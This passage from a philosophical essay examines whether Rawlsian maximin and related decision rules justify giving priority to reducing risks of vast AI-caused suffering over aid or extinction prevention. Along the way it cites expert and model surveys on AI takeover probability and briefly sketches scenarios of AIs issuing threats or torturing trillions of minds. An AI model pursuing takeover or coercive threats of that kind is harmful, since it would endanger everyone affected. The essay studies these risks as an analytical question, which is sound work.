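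Part of the disagreement is about what the question means. One commenter on the survey of safety leaders gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will take over within ten years, but mostly agreed with an estimate that a takeover would have only about a one in four chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9 per cent chance of extinction, so the same person could report 35 per cent or 9 per cent, depending on which outcome the survey asked about.

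Selection bias explains some of the rest. As the survey's organisers acknowledge, most people who attend a summit on existential risk have already decided that the risk is serious.

Unlike the other groups' answers, those from language models hardly vary. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models, the median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Asking more models would therefore not give a donor much independent evidence.

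#### Whether disagreement amounts to deep uncertainty

Disagreement about a probability does not by itself make it unknowable. If ten doctors give different odds for an operation, the patient can rely on the one with the best record or take an average. Neither method works well for human extinction, because nobody has a record of predicting it and the choice of average makes a large difference. The AI researchers' median estimate was 5 per cent, but their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

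Averaging also hides how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for many forecasts about AI in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Disagreement between the experts accounted for only about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

But even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it, even if they can't narrow the range. We can do the same with probabilities. Suppose the money for a project could instead save a hundred lives, and the project would certainly prevent a disaster that might otherwise kill ten thousand people. The project is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent. We can therefore justify it knowing only that the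 chance is between 5 and 70 per cent, but a range of 0.1 to 70 per cent would be too wide because it includes chances below 1 per cent.

If the disaster would kill eight billion people, the breakeven point falls to 1 in 80 million, and nearly every estimate in the table is above it. But no donation would certainly prevent extinction, so these estimates alone don't show that we know enough to do without maximin. A donor needs to know how much a gift would change the risk, and none of these surveys asked about that. Counting only people now alive, a gift that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, while one that lowers it by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life. It is hard to see what evidence could show which of these is closer to the truth.

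Less is known about vast suffering, since there are hardly any estimates even of the risk itself. Even researchers who work on the worst suffering risks tend to think them much less likely than extinction, which gives a rough upper limit on their probability, but nobody has a well-supported lower limit.

Aid is different because researchers can compare how many children die with and without malaria nets. Rawls imagined people who were equally ignorant about every option, whereas a donor knows a good deal about one option and very little about the other two. Maximin makes no use of the better information, because it compares a net and a research grant only by the worst that could follow from each.

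#### Too poor to use, but good enough to count

The first condition also seems to conflict with the realism condition. If we know nothing about how likely an outcome is, it is hard to see how we could tell that it is realistic. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the probabilities must be unclear but not completely absent. Any evidence that an outcome could really happen is also evidence, however weak, about how likely it is.

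Hopster illustrates this with an invented estimate that the West Antarctic ice sheet has a 1 to 18 per cent chance of having already become unstable. The range is too wide for a precise comparison of costs and benefits, because the expected damage is eighteen times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. But even a 1 per cent chance is far too high to ignore, so the estimate still shows that the danger is real.

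The economist and philosopher John Broome thinks the lack of firm figures is no reason to abandon expected value, and that we have to give each event the best probability we can on the evidence we have. Hopster thinks this leads to either paralysis or false precision, and that analysts who want exact figures tend to leave out the catastrophes they can't quantify.

The ice sheet fits Hopster's answer well because its whole range of probabilities is above any sensible threshold. For AI workers who suffer in huge numbers, a fair range might run from 0.01 to 10 per cent. If we ignore outcomes below 0.1 per cent, the threshold falls inside that range, and we can't say whether the outcome counts. Weaker evidence makes a scenario meet Rawls's first condition more clearly but Gardiner's less clearly. Vast suffering easily meets Rawls's first condition because the evidence is so weak, which is also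 part of why its realism is in doubt.

### Gains that matter little

Sunstein uses two options to explain why Rawls's second condition matters. The first gives 10 at best and −5 at worst, and the second gives 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first. That is a good choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death and the difference between 10 and 15 is a slightly nicer holiday, but a bad one if the stakes are reversed. To judge the choice, we have to know how much better or worse the outcomes are, not only their order.

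A donor who puts suffering-risk reduction first gives up the good that the same money would do elsewhere. If it would have gone to aid, a child who might have lived may die, and it would be strange to say that this matters little. Rawls's parties may reasonably be content with a decent minimum because they are deciding how much they care about their own prospects, but donors decide for other people and are not entitled to be content on a child's behalf.

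The second condition describes someone who turns down a risky chance of more because the safe option already provides enough. But giving to aid is not much of a gamble, because its benefits are fairly reliable, while the benefits of the cautious option may never come.

If the money would otherwise have gone to preventing extinction, the donor gives up a slightly better chance of a good long future. Someone who adds up welfare will think this loss could be enormous, given how many people might live in that future. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people will think it much smaller, but still has a strong reason to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone alive.

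According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gains could outweigh them. On this reading, the condition can hold even when the gains are large, as long as they are of a kind that can't make up for the disaster. People who believe that nothing can offset extreme suffering could then set aside the happiness of a long future. They can't set aside the benefits of aid so easily, because some diseases that kill poor people are agonising, and aid prevents some of that suffering.

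#### One donor and a whole society

Whether the losses are tolerable also depends on who is choosing. If one donor moves one gift from malaria nets to research on suffering risks, one child may die who would otherwise have lived, but other donors still buy nets and governments still prepare for pandemics. If a whole society moved all its resources to that research, it would abandon everyone who depends on aid and leave itself open to every other danger.

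Rawls seemed to draw a line of this kind. The economist John Harsanyi had attacked maximin with small examples, such as a doctor with enough of a drug for only one of two patients. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of a society and not for doctors. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" in a postscript to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975). He asked whether morality changes above some number of people, and pointed out that a health service faces the doctor's problem with hundreds of thousands of patients.

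The exchange was about sharing goods fairly. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) stresses that this is a separate matter from choosing under uncertainty. But Harsanyi's challenge applies to both, and it can be answered in the donor's case without a special number. Maximin is reasonable when little is lost by following it, and this principle gives different results for one gift and an entire budget because the losses differ.

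This doesn't always favour the small chooser. A rich society could spend 0.1% of its income on suffering risks and hardly notice, while a donor with a single gift to make must give up whatever else that gift could have done. But a society that follows maximin will have trouble knowing when to stop. The first research projects may be very useful and the thousandth almost useless, but maximin recommends funding the thousandth too if it makes the worst case even slightly less bad.

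Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of which have a 90 per cent chance of happening. It can eliminate any of them, but only at a high price. Under maximin it would spend its money on the catastrophes first, and might have nothing left after dealing with one. The likely hazards would then probably occur. Sunstein thinks maximin has little appeal in such a case.

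### Outcomes one can hardly accept

We could hardly accept a future of vast suffering, but Rawls's third condition makes sense only if the chooser also has a safer option. His principles of justice were meant to guarantee a satisfactory minimum, just as Gardiner's option B guarantees that the chooser will suffer nothing worse than a slap.

None of the three uses of resources guarantees anything like this. Research on suffering risks might make vast suffering less likely or less extensive, but can't rule it out, and it does little about pandemics or poverty. Someone who chooses this research could still end up in a world where AI tortures trillions of minds, one where everyone is dead, or one where children go on dying of malaria. The cautious option has unacceptable outcomes too, so rejecting the other options does not eliminate such outcomes.

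A defender could drop the guarantee and say that a terrible worst case is still better than a more terrible one. That is true, but it weakens the second condition, because people have good reason to care about what lies above the best available guarantee when that guarantee is dreadful. Suppose a patient will die in two months without treatment. One drug is certain to give her three months. Another may cure her, though she doesn't know the odds, and if it fails she will die in two. Maximin favours the first drug, yet many sensible people would choose the second because they could not be content with only three months.

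The analogy is imperfect, because an extra month matters less than reducing vast suffering. If research could reliably spare a trillion minds from torture, that would be a huge gain even if another trillion still suffered. But then the size of the improvement, together with some confidence that the research would achieve it, would justify the choice. Rawls's argument relies instead on reaching safety.

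The condition also does not single out suffering risks. Most people could hardly accept human extinction, and few parents could accept the death of a child from a disease that a cheap net would have prevented. Someone choosing in ignorance of who they would be might find both unacceptable, along with vast suffering. A person who put either extinction prevention or aid first could therefore also say that the alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept.

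Perhaps the degree of unacceptability is what matters. A uniformly miserable future would be far worse than extinction, and extinction far worse than one child's death. Sunstein's view supports considering these differences, since he thinks maximin is most attractive when one action's worst case is much worse than another's. But if vast suffering could follow from all three actions, their worst cases may be almost equally bad, even though vast suffering is much worse than extinction.

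### Objections to the rule itself

Harsanyi also had a more basic objection to maximin, which doesn't depend on its use in theories of justice. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. Because the worst that can happen if you take the Chicago job is death, a follower of maximin has to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi wrote, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

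The mistake, in his view, is that maximin violates a requirement of continuity. A tiny change in probability ought not to make an enormous difference to what is reasonable. Suppose the New York job is worth 10, the Chicago job 100 and death −10,000. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected value of going to Chicago is

100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 100 − 10,100p

This is greater than 10 if p is below about 0.9 per cent. Someone who maximises expected value will fly if the risk is one in a million and stay at home if it is one in ten. Someone who uses maximin will fly only if a crash is impossible.

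Rawls's first condition rules out maximin in these examples, because we know roughly how often planes crash and cars hit pedestrians. But this reply gets weaker the more we know about the limits of a probability. Suppose nobody can say exactly how likely a galaxy-wide torture chamber is, but everyone agrees the chance is below one in a thousand. The first condition might still hold, since a range with no lower limit is very insecure. Yet someone following maximin would let an outcome that everyone thinks very unlikely decide the whole choice, which is what Harsanyi objected to.

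Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but he thought it did so only when the expected value of its choice was equal or close to that of the best alternative. If he is right, an argument for reducing suffering risks doesn't need maximin, because expected value would support the same choice whenever that choice was reasonable. A defender of maximin can reply that under deep uncertainty nobody can check whether the two rules agree, because checking requires probabilities.

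Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about morality than about the logic of decisions. Rawls left probabilities out of his thought experiment to represent ideals such as autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone to represent impersonality. This is a good defence of Rawls's theory of justice, but it doesn't help the donor much, because moral reasons to exclude probabilities from an imaginary contract don't imply that a real person should ignore the available probabilities.

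#### Infinite risk aversion

Many economists make the related objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Most people are somewhat averse to risk. For example, they insure their houses, although on average they pay more in premiums than they receive in claims. But they will accept a slightly worse worst case for a large enough gain. Sunstein gives an example with two options. One has a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of something terrible. The other has a 60 per cent chance of something very bad and a 40 per cent chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second, which seems mad.

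Sunstein rejects the objection as a general one because it assumes that we know the probabilities, which we don't under pure uncertainty. A person can't be infinitely averse to a one-in-a-million risk without knowing that the risk is one in a million. He accepts that a version of the objection could work under bounded uncertainty. If we know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, accepting any loss to avoid it does look like extreme risk aversion. How well the objection works against the argument about suffering therefore depends on whether we can put a low upper limit on the probability of vast suffering.

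#### Triviality

The opposite objection is that maximin is unnecessary when Rawls's conditions hold fully. People then give up almost nothing they care about by choosing cautiously, so almost every sensible rule recommends the cautious choice. For example, if people can avoid a possible catastrophe by paying a dollar, they should pay it, with or without a theory of maximin.

Sunstein answers that real decisions are seldom so easy, because precautions usually require giving up something important. But then the second condition usually fails. A supporter of maximin can either keep the condition and apply the rule only in easy cases, or drop it and explain why people should follow maximin even when they must give up a great deal. Elster did something like the latter for nuclear power, though Sunstein remarks that Elster's example now looks badly out of date. The argument for suffering-risk reduction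 also requires dropping the condition, since a donor who follows it gives up things that matter. Rawls's reasoning doesn't support that, because he recommended maximin only to people who had little to lose by it.

#### Losing the miracles

Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases, so it ignores their possible benefits. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, some of which might seem like miracles. If two options have roughly equal downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, he would choose that one.

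The objection can still apply even though funding research on suffering risks doesn't require anyone to give up the benefits of AI, because someone who follows maximin has no reason to compare only three kinds of donation. If a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI were possible and enforceable, it might remove the possibility of AI-caused suffering altogether, which no research programme can do. Maximin would then favour the ban over the research, and the lost benefits would be as large as Sunstein fears. The ban would come closer to meeting Rawls's third condition, since it would offer some safety, but it would be further from meeting his second.

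### Which of the conditions hold

The first condition holds fairly well for the choice between suffering-risk reduction and extinction prevention. Nobody can say with any confidence how much a donation to either would change the future, and even the size of the risk of vast suffering is largely unknown. The condition holds only partly when aid is one of the options, because donors have good evidence about the effects of aid.

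The second condition fails for aid on almost any view, since the gains are lives saved and serious suffering relieved. It also fails for extinction prevention, except perhaps for people who think nothing can make up for extreme suffering. A small precaution by a rich society could come close to meeting the condition, but that would justify spending something on suffering risks, not putting them first.

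The third condition is only half met. Extinction prevention and aid both leave open an outcome we could hardly accept, but so does suffering-risk reduction, and Rawls's case for caution depends on having an option that rules out such an outcome.

The fourth premise is therefore false as it stands. Rawls thought his conditions worked best in combination, and here only one of them holds to a great degree. This doesn't make precaution unreasonable. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule, including Gardiner's, covers every sensible precaution people take. Sunstein also thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, even at the risk of taking too many. But a person who puts suffering risks first on these grounds can't appeal to Rawls's conditions, and needs to show that the precautions would do enough good to justify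 their downsides.

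## Choosing between actions when none rules out the worst

Even if Rawls's conditions held and a donor ought to choose by maximin, the argument would still need its fifth premise, that reducing suffering risks improves the worst case more than preventing extinction or giving aid does. But much of the proposed work would only make vast suffering less likely, and maximin ignores how likely an outcome is.

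In an example that illustrates the problem, vast suffering has a value of −1,000, extinction 0 and a good future +1,000. The probability of extinction is 10 per cent, the probability of vast suffering is v, and a good future has the remaining probability. Suffering-risk reduction halves v. Extinction prevention cuts the probability of extinction to 8 per cent and raises the other two in proportion to their original sizes, since people who survive may still end up in either future. Aid leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 1 to the value of every outcome. No donor could halve a risk to the whole future, but large effects make the arithmetic easier to follow.

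If v is 5 per cent, the three actions look like this:

| Action | Vast suffering | Extinction | Good future | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-risk reduction | 2.5% | 10% | 87.5% | −1,000 |
| Extinction prevention | 5.1% | 8% | 86.9% | −1,000 |
| Aid | 5% | 10% | 85% | −999 |

Maximin favours aid by a single point. Halving the chance of vast suffering from 5 to 2.5 per cent makes no difference under maximin, because the worst outcome is still possible. Bostrom's result about partying is the same, with extinction in place of vast suffering.

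The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) makes the same point about nuclear war in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* A campaign against nuclear weapons may make war less likely without making it impossible, so a follower of maximin would prefer a health programme that does a little good in every possible future. Buchak imagines the reasoning as "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!"

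### Making the worst outcome less bad

Suffering-risk reduction would do better if it made vast suffering less severe. Raising the worst outcome from −1,000 to −998 would give it the highest security level of the three, and any improvement of more than 1 would be enough. The reply to Bostrom's argument relied on a table with an improvement of this kind.

Some research does aim to make the worst outcome less severe. If the methods that Oesterheld and colleagues tested for redirecting threats worked in general, an AI whose threat failed might burn money instead of torturing anyone. But the methods might fail, and the security level stays at −1,000 as long as vast suffering at full severity is a realistic possibility. Even a perfect defence against threats would do nothing about a cruel ruler, so research would have to make the worst outcome less severe on every realistic route to raise the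 security level.

Aid's lead is just as fragile, because it depends on aid doing some good even in the worst future. Buchak's main model of a steady programme assumes that the programme adds nothing if the terrible event happens. On that assumption, all three actions in the example have a security level of −1,000, and maximin can't choose between them. Aid could even make the worst outcome slightly worse, because a child saved by a malaria net might live long enough to become one of the AI's victims. How a donor spends their whole budget would then depend on whether a net does a tiny amount of good or harm in a world of vast suffering.

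Considering the best outcomes as well doesn't help. The Hurwicz criterion, explained in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The best outcomes here are 1,000, 1,000 and 1,001, so aid again wins by one point, whatever the weights. Changes in probability don't affect this score either.

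### Comparing the second-worst outcome

When the worst outcomes tie, a chooser could compare the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until the actions differ. Decision theorists call this rule leximin. It requires a list of states of the world. The table gives a simple list, which assumes that aid does no good in the first state.

| State of the world | Suffering-risk reduction | Extinction prevention | Aid |
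|---|---|---|---|
| Vast suffering comes whatever anyone does | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Vast suffering comes unless people work against it | 1,000 | −1,000 | −999 |
| Extinction comes whatever anyone does | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction comes unless people work against it | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A good future comes whatever anyone does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Every action has the same worst result, −1,000, so leximin compares the second-worst results. These are 0 for suffering-risk reduction, −1,000 for extinction prevention and −999 for aid, so leximin favours suffering-risk reduction. Like maximin, leximin uses no probabilities, which makes it the repair most similar to the original rule.

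Small changes to the table can reverse this result. If aid does add its one point in the first state, aid wins at the first comparison, as before. If we add a state in which suffering-risk research backfires and causes vast suffering, suffering-risk reduction has two results of −1,000, and aid wins at the second comparison.

Even the order of the other two actions then depends on how we describe the world. With the backfiring state included, both have two results of −1,000, and leximin ranks extinction prevention higher because it does better further up the list. But suppose we split the second state into one where the suffering would come from threats and one where it would come from a cruel ruler. Extinction prevention now has three results of −1,000 while suffering-risk reduction still has two, so leximin reverses their order, although we have only described the same possibilities in more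 detail. A chooser with probabilities could avoid this by dividing the original state's probability between the two new ones, but leximin doesn't use probabilities.

### Judging each action by its lowest expected value

A better-known fix, maxmin expected utility, uses probabilities without requiring anyone to know them exactly. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a formal foundation in 1989. The chooser starts with a set of admissible probability distributions, calculates each action's expected value under each one, and picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

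Such rules can explain a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this. When they prefer the first urn for a bet on red, they seem to think red has less than an even chance in the second, but when they prefer it for a bet on black, they seem to think the same about black. Someone who judges every bet on the second urn by its lowest possible chance of winning will prefer the first urn both times.

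In the example about the future, the uncertain probability is v. With v written as a fraction, so that 5 per cent is 0.05, the expected values are:

- Suffering-risk reduction: 900 − 1,000v
- Extinction prevention: 920 − 2,044v
- Aid: 901 − 2,000v

All three fall as v rises, so each action's lowest expected value comes at the top of the range.

| Highest admissible value of v | Suffering-risk reduction | Extinction prevention | Aid |
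|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 850 | 818 | 801 |
| 1.9% | 881 | 881 | 863 |
| 1% | 890 | 900 | 881 |
| 0.01% | 900 | 920 | 901 |

Suffering-risk reduction ranks first if v could be as high as 5 per cent, but extinction prevention ranks first if v is at most 1 per cent. They change places when the top of v's range is about 1.9 per cent, where 900 − 1,000v equals 920 − 2,044v. Aid overtakes suffering-risk reduction only when the top of the range is below 0.1 per cent.

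This makes the donor's choice depend on one end of a range that nobody can estimate well. Someone who thinks v lies between 0 and 5 per cent scores the actions the same way as someone certain that it is 5 per cent. Buchak describes a less pessimistic rule, α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of an action's lowest and highest expected values. With a range of 0 to 5 per cent, a person who gives the highest value a quarter of the weight in effect sets v at 3.75 per cent, which is still above the switching point. With a range of 0 to 2 per cent, the same person would in effect use 1.5 per cent and choose extinction prevention.

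The switching point also depends on the other numbers. If vast suffering is worth −10,000, suffering-risk reduction comes first whenever the top of the range is above about 0.35 per cent. Unlike under maximin, the answer now depends heavily on how much worse than extinction vast suffering is, so disputes about how to weigh suffering against happiness affect it even for people who rank the outcomes in the same order. The chance of extinction matters too. If it could be as high as 30 per cent, and extinction prevention would still cut it by a fifth, the switching point would rise to about 5.1 per cent.

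#### Not knowing whether the work will help

So far the example has relied on the assumption that suffering-risk reduction is certain to halve v. If so, knowing less about v strengthens the case for this work. If v could be anything up to 90 per cent, the lowest expected values would be 0 for suffering-risk reduction, −899 for aid and −920 for extinction prevention.

Ignorance about what the work achieves has the opposite effect. Suppose v is at most 5 per cent, and suffering-risk reduction might cut it by half or not at all. The lowest expected value of suffering-risk reduction is then 800, the same as for doing nothing, while aid still scores 801. Extinction prevention also scores 800 if it might have no effect. To beat aid in this example, suffering-risk reduction must be guaranteed to cut v by more than a hundredth of its value. That is a small cut, but donors to speculative research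 may not be able to guarantee it, since the research might achieve nothing or make things worse.

Stewart (2025) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the rule gives the same answer as maximin if the probabilities are unrestricted. The donor must then allow for the possibility that the worst outcome is certain whatever they do. Each action's lowest expected value is therefore the value of its worst outcome, and the scores return to −1,000, −1,000 and −999. The repair works only if the donor has grounds for thinking that the work reduces the risk, which is more than maximin requires them to know.

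Stewart also discusses a two-stage rule that draws on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The first stage keeps every action that has the highest expected value on at least one admissible probability, and the second applies maxmin expected utility to those that remain. If v lies between 0 and 5 per cent and the effects are as first described, aid is eliminated at the first stage because it never has the highest expected value, and the second stage favours suffering-risk reduction over extinction prevention. But if suffering-risk reduction and extinction prevention might both have no effect, aid passes the first stage and is chosen at the second. Stewart suggests that this order might make precaution acceptable to people who usually maximise expected value, because a cautious action must first do well on some reasonable view of the odds.

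Some theorists doubt that avoiding ambiguity is rational. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show why Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to unknown odds. Nehring thinks people facing unknown odds should aim for robustness instead, and accepts that robust choices will sometimes break the usual standards of consistency.

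### Two reasons to focus on the worst case

Halving v has two separate advantages, making a low score less likely and making the score less uncertain. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) helps to explain why they are separate by distinguishing two attitudes that could lead someone to focus on the worst case. An ambiguity-averse person has no sharp probabilities and decides as if the true ones were unfavourable. A risk-avoidant person gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are sharp.

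If we learned that the chance of vast suffering was exactly 5 per cent, someone who was cautious only out of ambiguity aversion would have no further reason to be, and could maximise expected value. A risk-avoidant person would remain cautious, because knowing the odds doesn't make the outcome less terrible.

Buchak's paper on charity shows how the two attitudes can favour different causes. In its main example, a terrible event is worth −100, a wonderful one is worth 100, and a future with neither is worth 0. A donor can choose among three programmes:

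- A steady programme, such as one that distributes malaria nets, adds slightly more than 1 to the ordinary future.
- "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of the terrible event by one percentage point.
- An "existential lottery" ticket raises the chance of the wonderful event by one percentage point.

Each programme adds 1 to the expected value, so someone who only maximises expected value has no preference among them. A risk-avoidant donor chooses the insurance, because it helps in the cases that would otherwise go worst, and ranks the lottery ticket last.

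Now suppose the insurance and the lottery ticket might each change the probability of its outcome by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Each then adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to the expected value. An ambiguity-averse donor who looks at the lower figure prefers the steady programme, which adds 1 for certain. This donor is also indifferent between the insurance and the lottery ticket, because a gain in expected value counts the same whether it comes from making a disaster less likely or a triumph more likely.

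The first premise of the argument about suffering relies on unknown probabilities, and therefore on ambiguity aversion. But ambiguity aversion alone gives no special importance to the worst outcomes, and it counts against work whose effects are uncertain. Without risk avoidance, the argument doesn't explain why preventing vast suffering should matter more than an equal gain in expected value elsewhere.

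Ambiguity aversion can still support suffering-risk reduction because, as Buchak notes, a gift sometimes reduces ambiguity already in the world. If v lies between 0 and 5 per cent, the expected value of aid is between 801 and 901, while that of suffering-risk reduction is between 850 and 900. The second range is half as wide because the work halves v, which is partly why it did well under maxmin expected utility. This advantage again depends on knowing that the work is effective.

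Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution because it identifies the ethical facts that ought to matter to people who support precaution. But a risk-avoidant person needs probabilities to weight, and the donor doesn't have reliable ones. One could combine the two attitudes by calculating a risk-weighted expected utility for each probability in a range. Whether the insurance or the steady programme ranks first then depends on which attitude is stronger.

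Reasonable risk avoidance also has limits. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) holds that people can reasonably differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes in their own lives. Someone with a one in ten chance of success as a musician may reasonably choose a safer career in law. But if success in music is worth ten times as much as success in law, and the chance of it is 98 per cent, choosing law would be too cautious.

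Buchak thinks that when we decide for other people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should give worse outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. Buchak applies this principle to climate policy, where it supports costly precautions even against a fairly small risk of disaster. It might support precautions against vast suffering too, since most of the possible victims don't exist yet and nobody can ask them. Unlike maximin, it allows a large enough benefit in the better futures to outweigh a small improvement in the worst one, so a donor who follows it has to count the children who would otherwise have received malaria nets.

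### Making the worst outcome as unlikely as possible

Perhaps the simplest way to make halving v count is to choose the action that makes vast suffering least likely. In the example, the probability of vast suffering is v/2 with suffering-risk reduction, v with aid and about 1.02v with extinction prevention. Suffering-risk reduction ranks first and extinction prevention last for any v above zero. Preventing extinction raises the probability slightly because some of the futures it saves contain vast suffering.

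This rule doesn't need numerical probabilities. We only need to know that vast suffering is less likely with one action than with another, and we can sometimes know that without knowing how much less likely it is. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of solar geoengineering, deliberate attempts to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Scientists might have good reason to think it would make a climate catastrophe less likely, even if they couldn't quantify the reduction.

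The rule needs a category of outcomes to minimise. If "the worst outcome" meant one worth exactly −1,000, aid would rank first, because it raises that outcome's value to −999 and so makes −1,000 impossible. We therefore have to treat vast suffering as a single category and decide which futures belong in it.

A more serious problem is that nothing outside the category matters. Suppose a programme would lower v by one in a billion but also reduce the value of every good future from 1,000 to 1. The rule would require the programme, even though the reduction in v would be far too small for anyone to detect and expected value would fall by about 850 if v is 5 per cent.

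According to Stewart, the philosopher Paul Bartha and several co-authors have proposed avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. The second step would be a sensible way to choose between two actions that are equally good at avoiding catastrophe. It would not rule out the programme just described, because that programme would already have been selected at the first step.

### What precautionary rules cannot combine

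In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two theorems that he thinks show the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing actions. Stewart has since proved stronger versions that also cover deep uncertainty. These versions don't require the chooser to compare the likelihoods of every pair of events or to rank every pair of outcomes.

Stewart's first theorem concerns a rule much like the one that minimises the probability of vast suffering. The rule prefers the action less likely to lead to catastrophe, and if two actions are equally likely to lead to one, it rules out neither. Suppose there are two levels of vast suffering, worth −1,000 and −10,000. One action has a 4 per cent chance of the milder level and a 1 per cent chance of the severe one, and another reverses these chances. Both have a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits either, yet the first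 is obviously better. The theorem generalises this conflict, which a defender of precaution can avoid fairly easily by comparing severity when two actions are equally likely to lead to catastrophe.

The second theorem is harder to avoid because it uses a weaker precautionary rule. The rule applies when each of two actions could lead to one catastrophe and the two catastrophes are equally bad. The chooser must then reject the action more likely to lead to catastrophe, if the difference in probability is large enough and neither probability is negligible. Stewart proves that nobody can follow this rule and also accept such an increase in risk in exchange for other benefits in even one case.

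The repairs to maximin resolve this conflict differently. If v is at most 1 per cent, a follower of maxmin expected utility chooses extinction prevention, even though vast suffering is about twice as likely with it as with suffering-risk reduction. This choice breaks the precautionary rule if we count only vast suffering as catastrophic and regard a doubled risk as a large enough difference. A person who minimises the probability of vast suffering follows the precautionary rule but can never accept such a trade-off, and no rule could both satisfy the precautionary rule and allow the trade-off.

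Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that refusing trade-offs is not incoherent. Peterson introduced the trade-off condition specifically for his theorem, and people who think some outcomes are too terrible to weigh against ordinary benefits never accepted it. This seems right as a point of logic, and those who believe nothing can offset extreme suffering might be quite willing to reject the condition.

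Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research even though it plausibly increases the risk of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer road deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. Someone who refused all such trade-offs would have to oppose any research that raised the risk by more than a negligible amount, however many lives it would save. Stefánsson considers this absolutism too implausible to deserve serious discussion, and notes that many defenders of precaution reject it too.

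Boyer-Kassem's other main objection is that Peterson's version of the rule compares only the most likely catastrophe that each action could cause. In the example with v at 5 per cent, if extinction counts as a catastrophe, it is the most likely one for all three actions. Suffering-risk reduction leaves the probability of extinction at 10 per cent, and extinction prevention lowers it to 8 per cent. If that difference is enough to matter, the rule favours extinction prevention and ignores vast suffering, although vast suffering is worse, which no sensible advocate of precaution would want. Stefánsson accepts that the rule suits only choices with one possible catastrophe for each action, but adds that a general principle that fails in those simple cases still has a problem.

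#### Allowing small increases in risk

A moderate defender of precaution may want to ignore small increases in risk and reject only large ones. Stefánsson proves that this leads to intransitive preferences, given a weak condition about trade-offs and a technical assumption about likelihoods. For example, suppose an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in v is small enough to ignore, and a modest benefit makes up for it. Forty such increases raise v from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Each step looks acceptable, so if preferences were transitive, the last situation would be at least as good as the first. But under this rule, someone who compares the two directly must reject the last, because the risk of catastrophe is much larger.

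Another option is to tolerate any risk below a fixed threshold. This keeps preferences transitive, but Stefánsson shows that it conflicts with a principle he calls sub-alternative dominance. Roughly, if one plan is better than another in each of its parts, it should be better overall. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a government could approve twenty AI projects that each add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, because each is well below the threshold on its own. Together they would bring the risk to about 2 per cent. To prevent this, officials would have to evaluate every policy they will ever consider in a single decision, which Stefánsson says is obviously not feasible.

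## Whether the argument recommends letting humanity go extinct

If vast suffering is the worst outcome, and only a surviving civilisation or its machines could cause it, the surest way to avoid it might be for civilisation to end. Someone who reasons from the worst case would then have a reason to oppose efforts to prevent extinction, and perhaps to hasten it. Many people would take this as proof that worst-case reasoning is mistaken.

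Strict maximin would recommend pressing a button that painlessly ended all sentient life with no chance of failure, however likely a good future was. The worst possible result would then be an empty world rather than vast suffering. But no such button exists, and every real action leaves vast suffering possible, so strict maximin hardly distinguishes between real actions. In practice, the objection that the argument recommends extinction matters more for rules that take account of probabilities.

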